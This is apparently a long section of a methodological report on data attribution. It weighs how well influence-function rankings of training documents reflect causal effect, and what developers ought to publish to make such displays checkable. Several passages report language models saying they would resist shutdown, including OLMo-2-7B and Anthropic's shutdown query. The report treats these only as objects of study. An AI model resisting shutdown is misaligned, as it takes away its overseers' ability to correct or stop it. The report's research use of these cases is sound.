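Readers of an open corpus can catch this kind of problem. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compares EK-FAC with a newer method on the open model Pythia-2.8B and prints the three most influential samples from each. Both methods performed poorly, though the test ranked only 400 training samples, and there may have been nothing relevant among them. A power law fitted to the scores would not have revealed either problem.

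A developer can also break the scores down by subject when the documents are open. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) does this for Pythia models and their public corpus, the Pile. With scientific text as the target, scientific documents were strongly over-represented in the top 5 per cent early in training, but less so later. With books or hobbies as the target, documents about science and technology were over-represented in the bottom 5 per cent early in training. Two rankings with the same distribution of scores could therefore have entirely different documents at the top. Cohere's counts of sources provide some of this information for a private corpus.

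## Testing the documents' effect by removing data and retraining

Reading a document and examining the distribution of influence scores do not show that the model would have behaved differently without that document. A reader can judge whether the document and the output are about the same thing, but the document's effect also depends on what the model learns from the rest of the corpus. A document that clearly states a fact has almost no effect if the corpus repeats that fact a thousand times. A page that never states the fact may still help the model produce it by making a name more probable.

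*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates a document's relevance from its effect. The team fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on web text containing a hundred added copies each of some problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The fine-tuned models solved 82 to 90 per cent of the copied problems and about 10 per cent of the others. A text encoder called AirRep, which doesn't use the fine-tuned model's gradients, then searched the training data for the copies. It put the right copy in its top ten for 90 per cent of the problems that the models had memorised and 94 per cent of those they had not. Every copy was perfectly relevant to its problem, so relevance couldn't be used to tell which copies had led to memorisation.

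LoGRA, an influence method that compresses the gradients, also had trouble finding the copies, though an influence method should do better here. For one of these models, it ranked the copy in the top 0.2 per cent for only 15 of the 45 copied problems. For 12 it ranked the copy near the bottom, as if training on the problem had made the answer less likely. The other 18 copies had scores close to zero, possibly because a memorised text leaves only a small and erratic gradient.

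### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured relevance and effect separately. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a publicly downloadable collection of 365 million web passages, and scored every passage so that no influential one was left out of the candidate set. Their 5,415 queries were short factual prompts, such as one asking which country Carleton College is in. The influence method, TrackStar, divides each gradient by its length and gives less weight to what the queries have in common, such as the wording of the prompt.

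They measured relevance by having another language model judge whether a passage stated the fact. To measure effect, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. They call this a tail-patch and averaged it over the top ten passages for each query.

| Ranking method | Queries with a fact-stating passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
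|---|---|---|
| BM25, a word-matching search | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without its Hessian approximation | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| The same, also without dividing by gradient length | 1.5% | +0.04% |

The word-matching search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much. A second experiment used 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences from a dataset that marks which sentences state each fact. Training on one of the marked sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.52 per cent on average, compared with 0.90 per cent for TrackStar's choices. Someone who chose the most relevant sentences by reading would therefore have chosen ones with less effect.

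The tail-patch is an easy test for an influence method, because a single training step from the finished model is close to what an influence score approximates. It also measures the effect of adding another copy of a sentence at the end of training. The model may already have learned the fact from that sentence, so a small tail-patch effect doesn't show that the sentence was unimportant earlier.

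Many of TrackStar's top passages didn't state the fact. TrackStar did well on facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, but even there only about 40 per cent of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40 per cent matched at least part of one entity's name. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may be guessing a nationality from a name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage was an announcement for a comedy podcast, a result Chang and colleagues attribute to noise.

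A reader could also invent an explanation for the podcast's high rank. Both the biography and the podcast rank at the top though neither states the fact, and only an experiment could show that the model learned something from one and not the other.

TrackStar's rankings corresponded more closely to which documents stated the fact as the models grew and trained for longer. This fits Anthropic's observation that larger models' top documents look more sensible, and is a reason to hope that reading documents is a better guide to their effect at 52 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

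### Training a model without the property

Removing data before training is a more demanding experiment than a tail-patch, which adds a document to a finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property that a filter can detect, then trained one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without that property. If the first model had an ability that the second lacked, they took the removed sentences to be the source of that ability and checked whether influence methods ranked those sentences highly.

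The models use the GPT-2 design, with 125 million parameters for the smaller training sets and 356 million for the larger ones. The training sets range from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Most come from Common Corpus, a public collection of openly licensed text. For each query, the team scored about 5 million sentences using plain gradient similarity, a version of TrackStar, and K-FAC, which is closely related to the EK-FAC method in the Anthropic and Cohere studies.

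Four of the properties are grammatical. The tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The table shows results for the largest training set. Precision@10 is the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that have the property. The figures here use rankings from K-FAC, which did best on all four properties.

| Property | Acceptable and unacceptable example | Accuracy with and without the data | Queries used | Precision@10 |
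|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98% and 91% | 69 | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% and 54% | 33 | 51% |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59% and 45% | 191 | 50% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75% and 50% | 354 | 30% |

The precision figures cover only queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because only those queries give evidence that the removed sentences mattered. To get these figures, the team ranked training sentences by their influence on the acceptable sentence minus their influence on the unacceptable one. For negative polarity items and reflexives, ranking by influence on the acceptable sentence alone was not enough to find the removed data. The published rankings for the shutdown answer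 and the slope questions use this simpler method, without subtraction. For the shutdown answer, Anthropic could subtract each document's influence on an answer that accepts shutdown, which would cancel much of the influence due to the style the two answers share.

With the same contrast, BM25, a word-matching method, found reflexives with 100 per cent precision, since the two sentences differ only in a word like "himself". It did as well as the best influence method on wh-islands and worse on the other properties.

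For reflexives, 30 per cent of the top sentences had the target property, but the other 70 per cent weren't necessarily wrong. Most of the sentences without a target property had something related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it pairs "boy" with a masculine pronoun. Sindlinger and colleagues count it as indirect support, which is plausible. But this is a reader's judgement, made after seeing the ranking, and they didn't retrain without these sentences to test it.

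### Facts that survive the removal of their sources

Facts were harder to isolate than grammar. The team trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tested it on a benchmark of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They considered the 3,221 facts whose two entities appear together in the corpus at least ten times, and counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer above all other candidates in three different wordings. For each learned fact, they removed every sentence they could match to both entities, as well as sentences naming just one of them, unless that entity was too common.

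Accuracy fell only from 20.5 per cent for the full model to 17.3 per cent for the filtered model. The full model got about 660 facts right. The filtered model got 261 of these wrong but still got about 400, or 60 per cent, right, even though the sentences that most readers would call their source had been removed from its training data. It also got about 160 facts right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers, since a model trained on few mentions of "Warsaw" is less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

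Some of the 400 may have survived because the filter missed a nickname or a pronoun, or because the answer was easy to guess. Chance in training could also explain some of the changes in both directions. The team trained each model once, so it's unclear how many of the 261 facts would have disappeared between two runs on identical data. They could have measured this by training a second full model on the same data with a different random seed.

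For the facts that disappeared, the best Precision@10 was 26 per cent on Wikipedia and 35 per cent in a parallel test on Common Corpus. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top-ten sentences named only one of the two entities and 19 per cent named both. About a fifth were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team attributes the fragments to the division by gradient length, which keeps long documents from dominating but gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

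A precision of 26 per cent is low, but it is far above chance. If 50 of 5 million sentences name both entities, a random list would have a precision of 0.001 per cent, and 26 per cent is 26,000 times that. The ranking is obviously related to the fact, but a reader who opens one of the ten sentences will probably find that it doesn't state the fact.

### Why averages held up better than lists

For the great majority of combinations of property, method and amount of training data, sentences with the property had higher average contrast scores than sentences without it. The exceptions were negative polarity items under gradient similarity, and reflexives under gradient similarity and K-FAC. Individual top-ten lists were much less consistent.

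Sentences with a given property can score detectably higher on average and still rarely appear in the top ten. Suppose 1 per cent of 5 million sentences have the property, and they score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than the rest on average. The average over those 50,000 sentences has a standard error of about 0.0045 standard deviations, so the difference is over 20 times its standard error. But if the scores are Gaussian, these sentences' expected share of the top ten rises only from 1 to about 1.6 per cent, and most top-ten lists will contain none of them.

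Averaging thousands of weak signals cancels out their noise, whereas a top-ten list selects the most extreme scores out of millions, where the noise is greatest. This is a reason to trust Cohere's correlations, which use all 5 million scores, more than any individual document in its demo. But the average is also an easier test to pass, because it only requires that a kind of document matter somewhat more than others, not that it be the main source of an answer.

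Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their experiment. They used one model design, at sizes far below those of the Cohere and Anthropic models. They chose properties that plausibly depend on particular sentences, which a willingness to be shut down almost certainly doesn't. Their scoring also differs from the developers' in a way that may matter. Both developers compress the query gradients to score many queries in one pass. When Sindlinger and colleagues tried this on 16 pairs per grammatical property, the rankings agreed only partly with those from their other K-FAC variants (rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.75). Precision was at most 6 percentage points below that of the best variant, so the lists differed more in their contents than in their quality.

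### Cohere's removal test

Ruis and colleagues tested whether highly ranked data affects a model, but on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, and ranked the examples by their influence on 50 test questions. Then they removed the top *k* examples, fine-tuned the original model on the remaining examples and measured its accuracy on those questions. They repeated each fine-tuning run five times with the data in a different order. For comparison, they also removed random examples, and examples chosen by TracIn, which here is gradient similarity without the curvature correction.

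| Examples removed | Random | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 56% | 44% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |

Removing the top examples clearly hurt performance more than removing random ones. With 2,000 removed, the gap was 19 percentage points, or nine to ten of the 50 questions. On RACE, a multiple-choice dataset, the gaps were smaller, at 5 to 8 points. The curvature correction, the computationally demanding part of the method, made a modest difference on DROP and none with 1,000 examples removed. It mattered more when the team fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text for three passes instead of one and measured how well the model predicted new text.

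The retraining test provides causal evidence, and it addresses a worry specific to the Cohere study, that influence on log-probability might be unrelated to getting answers right. It is weaker evidence about the documents that readers see. The smallest removal was 500 of 8,000 examples, or 6 per cent of the data. The same share of the pretraining candidate set would be about 300,000 documents, whereas the team searched the top 500 for answers. A method can rank the data well enough for the top 6 per cent to be useful even if its top ten documents are mostly noise.

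The size of the candidate set also matters. Chang and colleagues measured how high TRAK, an earlier influence method, ranked sentences that state a given fact. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence) was 0.401 among about 300 candidates and 0.001 among 19.6 million. TRAK lacks corrections that other methods have, so EK-FAC may not fail in the same way, but success with 8,000 examples is weak evidence that a method can rank 5 million well.

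Ruis and colleagues would like to see the same test run on a subset of pretraining data, but describe it as incredibly expensive. They also warn that influence functions estimate the effect of removing one document, and that removing many together can have effects that the individual scores don't capture.

### How well scores predict retraining

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests a whole set of influence scores at once, including how well they add up. The idea is to compare models trained on different subsets of the data. For a query *q* and subsets *A*₁ to *A*<sub>K</sub>,

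$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\rho\Bigl(\bigl[\textstyle\sum_{z\in A_j}s(q,z)\bigr]_{j=1}^{K},\ \bigl[r(q;A_j)\bigr]_{j=1}^{K}\Bigr)$$

where *s*(*q*, *z*) is the score of document *z*, *r*(*q*; *A*<sub>j</sub>) is how well a model trained on subset *j* does on the query, and ρ is the rank correlation. If the scores were exactly right and training had no randomness, the LDS would be 1. Scores with no connection to the effects of training would average 0.

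Dagli and colleagues report this measure for pretraining, using 256 subsets, 500 queries and models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. Their method, STRIDE, learns adjustments to the model's internal activations that imitate training on a subset, then finds which documents best explain those adjustments. It does not use document gradients. STRIDE scored highest, between 0.16 and 0.18, while LoGRA, the gradient-based influence method, scored between 0.11 and 0.13. On the three smaller models, a general-purpose text-embedding model, whose scores depend on the texts alone, was only about 0.01 behind LoGRA.

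A rank correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in rank, and 0.12 for about 1.4 per cent. Both are low for methods whose stated purpose is to predict the results of retraining. This may partly reflect the difficulty of the test, because random subsets of a large corpus resemble each other, and the differences between the resulting models may be mostly training noise. Training twice on each subset and measuring how well the two runs agree would show the highest score any method could achieve. Until somebody does that, the low correlations can't show that the influence scores are bad, but they are also little evidence that the scores are good.

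A tail-patch test of STRIDE's top examples found similarly small effects. Across four models and three list lengths, training on the top examples instead of random ones changed the log-probability by at most 0.0125, and in two of the 12 cases the change went in the wrong direction.

One of their examples is close to Anthropic's shutdown query. They prompted the open model OLMo-2-7B with "When humans try to shut me down, I will", and it continued that it would not be shut down, silenced or stopped. STRIDE ranked advice to federal contractors on preparing for a US government shutdown as the most influential text. It ranked an explanation of a computer command for ending a program, including the fact that the program can ignore the command, as the least influential. A reader would probably have expected the opposite ranking.

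This result doesn't contradict the Hal result, because it comes from a different model, corpus and method, and the continuation is a few defiant phrases rather than a reasoned refusal. The contractor advice may have ranked highly only because of the word "shutdown", or because of noise. If STRIDE had ranked a passage about a ship's computer first instead, the explanation would have been much more satisfying, but STRIDE's LDS would have been the same.

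### Attribution as a guide to choosing data

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that the value of attribution lies in finding properties of data that improve later training runs. They propose testing whether a property found through attribution helps select new data better than less compute-intensive methods do, such as classifiers that rate text quality. Both approaches must have the same total computing budget, including the compute used for attribution. They say their position fails if attribution doesn't lead to better selection under these conditions. The paper contains no new experiments.

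In *IF-Guide* (2025), Coalson, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Leaving out the top-ranked 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by 10 per cent at most, while leaving out half the documents reduced it by a third and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed up toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead scored individual tokens and suppressed the toxic ones during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. A top-k list of documents would have pointed to roughly the right data but still supported a poor decision about what to remove.

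Usefulness is a good standard because it is hard to fake, but the shutdown and slope studies were meant to answer a different question. A document that helped to form an ability may add nothing to the next run if the model can learn the same thing from other documents. Matlin and colleagues themselves distinguish evidence about which data contributed from evidence that changing the data helps, and add that a successful change doesn't confirm the explanation that inspired it. If Anthropic removed all the science fiction from its training data and the retrained model accepted shutdown, that would show that the fiction mattered, but not whether the original model had been imitating characters or had learned from them to plan.

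### Tests that a private developer could run

All of these tests need the model's weights or the corpus, and most need both. A developer has both and can publish the numerical results without releasing any documents.

| Test | What it requires | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Score altered or invented documents | The model and its curvature estimate | Which features of a text its score depends on |
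| Train for one more step on each top document, and on random ones | The model, its optimiser state and the documents | The effect of an extra copy on the finished model |
| Repeat the last part of pretraining without a group of documents | A late checkpoint and the corpus | The group's effect late in training |
| Train small models with and without the group | The corpus and several cheaper runs | Whether a small model needs the group |
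| Retrain the full model without the group | The corpus and the full pretraining budget, several times over | The group's effect on the model in question |

Anthropic's word-order experiment, with the invented president Zorald Pfaff, required no training. Invented facts would also suit a test with training, since the model couldn't have learned them from anything else in the corpus. A developer could write some sentences with the name first and others with the name last, continue training with them added to the data, and see which facts the model can complete.

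The developer would usually learn little from removing only the printed documents. Ten documents that score 0.1 each should change the log-probability of the completion by about 1 nat in total. Suppose that log-probability also varies between training runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The developer would then need about eight runs with the documents and eight without for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Removing 1,000 documents that average 0.01 would change the log-probability by about 10 nats, if their effects add up, and a single run of each kind could be enough. This is a reason to remove a whole category, as Sindlinger and colleagues did.

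For the slope questions, Cohere could remove every document that shows how to compute a slope and repeat the last part of the 7-billion-parameter model's pretraining. In a control run, it could instead remove the same number of documents about other mathematics, matched for source and length. If accuracy on slopes fell only when the slope documents were removed, and two-step arithmetic was unaffected in both runs, the result would support the role that the paper gives those documents. If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned the method before the checkpoint where retraining began.

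The test is harder to run for the shutdown answer. Training models the size of Anthropic's smallest, with 810 million parameters, would take the least compute, but the Hal passage ranks highly for the 52-billion-parameter model and not for the small one. If removing science fiction didn't change the small model's answer, we would learn little about the large one. Anthropic would have to work from a late checkpoint of the large model. It would also need a filter for stories about machines that want to live, which is much harder to write than a filter for slopes.

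Outsiders can run a rough tail-patch test on Cohere's larger model. They could download the public 35-billion-parameter version, train it for one step on each document in the online demo, do the same with random passages from a public web crawl, and compare the changes on the slope questions. The result would be approximate because the public model is a later version and the demo has only a few hand-picked documents. For Anthropic's study, outsiders have the top ten sequences for the shutdown query but not the model, so they could only test whether those sequences move some other model towards refusing.

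## What to publish beside the top documents

A developer may be unwilling to pay for retraining, but it can help outsiders judge a display of top documents for very little money. It can keep the corpus private and publish a few hundred more passages, along with a record of how it chose the ones it shows. The smallest useful report has six parts.

| What to publish | How much | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
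| The display rule, dated before anyone reads the documents | A paragraph | Choosing documents because they fit the conclusion |
| Every document from rank 1 to a fixed cut-off, with its score | 100 per query | Skipping documents that don't fit |
| Every query scored, with its completion | All of them | Reporting only the queries with striking results |
| Random documents from the candidate set | 100, or more if the property is rare | Mistaking a common property for a distinctive one |
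| The top documents for unrelated queries | 100 per query | Mistaking documents that rank high everywhere for evidence about one query |
| Each rater's label for each of these documents | All of them | Stretching a definition to fit the top documents |

At 512 tokens each, 100 documents come to roughly 40,000 words, which is too long for a paper but small as a download. The same random documents can be used for every query.

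### Deciding in advance what to show

A display rule determines which of the ranked documents readers see. Grosse and colleagues usually print the highest-ranked sequence that passes a sparsity filter, which checks whether a sequence's influence comes from only a few of its tokens. The filter uses the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

where *a*<sub>i</sub> is the influence of token *i*. The ratio is 1 if a single token accounts for all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally, and 0.58 if three do. The team treats any sequence above 2/3 as spurious, so the filter mainly removes sequences that owe their influence to one or two tokens.

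They adopted the filter because such sequences often appeared irrelevant to the query, but they don't know whether the high scores are errors or real influence. If the influence is real, the filter hides evidence that the model responds to isolated words and makes the remaining documents look more relevant than the ranking as a whole.

The team also made exceptions to the rule. For a word problem about a girl selling clips, they skipped five of the smallest model's sequences because those sequences only repeated words such as "add". They also showed the largest model's second-ranked sequence. For code that searches a sorted list, they showed the largest model's third-ranked sequence after filtering, to highlight an interesting case. For the paperclip query, they showed the fourth.

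Even a little freedom to choose which documents to show matters. If one random document in five would look relevant to a query, someone who can pick from the top five has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. Grosse and colleagues point out each exception, and their appendix prints the sequences they skipped for the largest model, so readers can see the alternatives. The crowdworker tables in the same paper go further by keeping the sparse sequences in the list, shaded grey.

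A developer could adopt that format as its rule, showing every sequence from rank 1 to 100 and marking the sparse ones and near-duplicates. It should publish the rule, with a date, before anyone opens the lists.

### Showing every query

A developer can follow its display rule and still mislead readers by choosing which queries to report. Anthropic lists 29 queries in an appendix and describes them as those presented in the study. But the team used 50 randomly selected queries for one of the paper's averages, so they scored at least 21 that are not on the list. They may have had ordinary reasons for leaving these out, but readers can't tell whether the omitted results were less striking. If each query had a 5 per cent chance of producing a striking list by luck, 50 independent queries would have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one.

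Ruis and colleagues publish all 100 queries for each model and explain how they chose the reasoning tasks. They tested the models on 100 questions of each type and kept the tasks where the models answered at least 80 per cent correctly. In their companion post, they add that they had to restrict the numbers used in the questions to reach this level. Readers therefore know that the results concern problems the models solve fairly reliably.

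Researchers who build generative models have long faced a similar suspicion about the examples they print. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) captions its generated images "fair random draws, not cherry-picked". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, prints four uncurated poems. The researchers explain that they first experimented with a few prompts, then took four outputs without further selection. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) shows an uncurated page of faces, and the researchers state that they used a setting that trades variety for image quality. The word "uncurated" is informative in the last two papers because the researchers also disclosed the choices they had made before drawing the samples.

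Publishing an unbroken list for every query also gives readers the top documents for unrelated queries. The developer should add each listed document's rank for all the other queries. For 100 documents and 100 queries, that is 10,000 numbers and no additional document text.

### How many random documents to read

The random documents must come from the candidate set, which can differ in make-up from the corpus. In their experiments on facts, Sindlinger and colleagues sampled 5 million sentences and then added all the training sentences they had matched to the fact in question. This was sensible for testing whether a method could find the matching sentences, but it made them more common in the candidate set than in the corpus. A random draw from the corpus would therefore have understated how many a ranking could include by chance.

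Suppose a rater reads *n* random documents and finds none with the property. The 95 per cent upper limit on the base rate is the value of *p* that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

which is close to 3/*n*. With 50 documents the limit is about 6 per cent, with 100 it is about 3 per cent, and with 300 it is about 1 per cent.

Fifty random documents are enough if 30 of the top 50 have the property, since 60 per cent is at least ten times the base rate. Fifty is far too few for Cohere's slope documents, which fill about 2.5 per cent of the top places on the larger model. Even if the rater found none in 50, such documents could still be more common in the candidate set than at the top. To show that they are at least ten times as common at the top, the rater would have to read about 1,200 random documents without finding one, even if the 2.5 per cent were exact.

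If some random documents also have the property, the rater has to compare the share of documents with it in each list. The table gives the number of documents needed from each list for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Share among top documents | Share among random documents | Documents needed from each list |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 23 |
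| 60% | 40% | 97 |
| 60% | 50% | 388 |
| 20% | 5% | 76 |
| 10% | 1% | 100 |

These figures come from a standard approximation, and a stricter test would need a few more documents, such as 28 instead of 23 in the first row. A top-ten list is too short even for that row. If six of ten top documents and two of ten random ones had the property, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 17 per cent of the time.

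Publishing documents from the rest of the ranking can also help. Interpretability researchers have done something similar with features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that they try to match with concepts. For each feature, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) shows the text that activates it most, along with text from successive intervals of activation, so a reader can see whether the apparent concept still appears when the activation is weak. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues had a language model rate examples at different activation strengths.

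A developer could also publish ten documents from around rank 1,000 and ten from around rank 100,000. If stories about machines that want to live were as common in those samples as in the top 100, their presence in the top 100 would be little evidence that such stories are especially influential.

### Why more queries can help more than more documents

The sample sizes above apply only if the documents are independent, and documents from the same query's list are not. In Anthropic's crowdworker study, for example, most of the smallest model's irrelevant documents came from the babysitter query. Someone who studied only that query would have concluded that the model's top documents were mostly irrelevant.

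Statisticians measure this clustering with the intraclass correlation ρ. It is 0 if two documents from the same query are no more alike than two from different queries, and 1 if all the documents for a query agree. With *Q* queries and *m* documents for each, the sample is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Qm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent documents. For the smallest model's relevance ratings, ρ comes out at a little over 0.5, though seven queries allow only a rough estimate. At 0.5, the 42 documents that workers read for this model are worth about 12 independent ones.

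| How a rater spends 100 readings | Equivalent independent documents if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 documents from one query | 2 |
| 10 documents from each of 10 queries | 18 |
| 1 document from each of 100 queries | 100 |

A developer who wants to make a general claim about a model should therefore spread the reading over many queries. If the claim is only about the shutdown answer, the developer should read more of that query's documents.

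Additional queries take more memory than additional readings do. Ruis and colleagues could hold the gradients of only about 80 queries in memory for one pass over the documents. The queries also have to differ in substance, but Cohere's 20 slope questions all involve the same procedure. The same documents recur across the top-document lists for similar queries, so reports should give both the number of distinct documents and the number of appearances, as Ruis and colleagues do for the slope documents.

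### The two studies against the list

| Item | Anthropic, 2023 | Cohere, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Display rule | Stated, with exceptions noted, but adopted after seeing results | Fixed cut-offs for analysis, but no stated rule for the demo |
| Unbroken lists | Top ten in full for the shutdown query and top five for paperclips; descriptions and scores of the top six for seven queries | None; selected documents only |
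| Every query | 29 printed, at least 50 scored | All 100 per model |
| Random documents | None | Three sets of 500, published only as category totals |
| Unrelated queries | Lists for different queries, but no ranks of one document across queries | Correlations between all queries; ranks across queries for a few documents |
| Labels | Free descriptions of 126 top query-document pairs | Totals for the top 500 documents per reasoning query, without matching labels for random documents |

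Anthropic's study is better for reading documents in order, and Cohere's is better for checking queries and scores.

Cohere's label totals show why readers need the labels for each document. For the linear equations, one label ("Math that contains linear equations but they are not solved") occurs 13,434 times, although there are only 10,000 query-document pairs. The companion post explains that the team grouped several labels together, so a pair could count more than once. Readers can't work out the share of pairs with the label from this total, but they could from a file with one row per pair. That file would contain no text from the corpus.

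A study of an open corpus can leave most of this work to its readers. Sindlinger and colleagues released their code, trained models and a grammatically annotated corpus of 10 billion tokens, so anyone with enough computing power can draw random documents or add queries.

### Copyright and personal data

A developer may say that it has no right to publish random documents from its corpus. The same concern applies to the top documents. The Hal passage in Anthropic's paper, for example, is a few hundred words from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. But a developer can leave out an awkward top document without anyone noticing, while for an honest random sample it has to keep whatever is drawn. That might include part of a book whose publisher would sue on learning that the developer had used it.

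The developer could withhold such documents and publish only their labels or a one-sentence description of each, like those Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote. If it can't publish even the labels, it should at least say how many documents are missing. Suppose it withholds five of 100 random documents and their labels, and 12 of the other 95 have the property. The share in the whole sample must then be between 12 and 17 per cent, which is precise enough for most claims.

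Personal data needs more care because a random web page may contain someone's name, address or medical history. Ruis and colleagues removed a username and a date from one of the documents in their post. Redactions like these rarely change a document's topic, such as slopes or survival. If the personal details are the whole point of a passage, the developer should withhold it and count it among the missing documents.

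### Trade secrets

The mix of sources in a corpus can be commercially valuable, and a random sample reveals something about it, but a sample of 100 documents doesn't reveal much. If ten of them were computer code, the share of code in the candidate set could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent.

Cohere has already published more revealing figures for one source, StackExchange. If it is 62 times as common among the larger model's top documents for reasoning as in the pretraining data, it can make up at most 100/62, or about 1.6 per cent, of the pretraining data.

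The objection is stronger for a sample of 1,200 documents, which would narrow the range for code to about 8 to 12 per cent. The texts would also show competitors how the developer cleans and formats its data. For a rare property, the developer could publish 100 texts and only the labels for the other 1,100. Readers could use the texts to check how the raters applied the definition, and the labels to estimate the base rate.

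### Whether to trust the developer's random sample

Outsiders can't check whether a sample from a private corpus is random. A developer could draw several samples and publish the one that makes its top documents look most distinctive. It could also make a mistake, such as sampling from only one part of the corpus.

A developer can rule out some of this by committing to the candidate set in advance. Before computing any scores, it numbers the documents, attaches a secret random string to each and publishes a cryptographic hash of every result. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes but doesn't reveal the text. The secret strings prevent outsiders from testing whether a text they already have is in the corpus. For 5 million documents, 32-byte hashes would total about 160 megabytes.

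The developer also announces a later public lottery draw and a formula that turns the result into 100 document numbers. After the draw, it publishes those documents with their secret strings, and anyone can recompute the hashes to confirm that they match. The developer can no longer swap an inconvenient document or draw again. If it withholds a document, everyone can see which number is missing. Running the same check on the top documents would show that they were in the candidate set before anyone knew their scores.

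This procedure can't show that the committed documents are a fair sample of what the model trained on, or that the published scores came from the model. A developer could remove most of the science fiction before committing to the set, and every hash would still match. To check both, an outside auditor would need access to the training records and enough computing time to rescore some of the documents.
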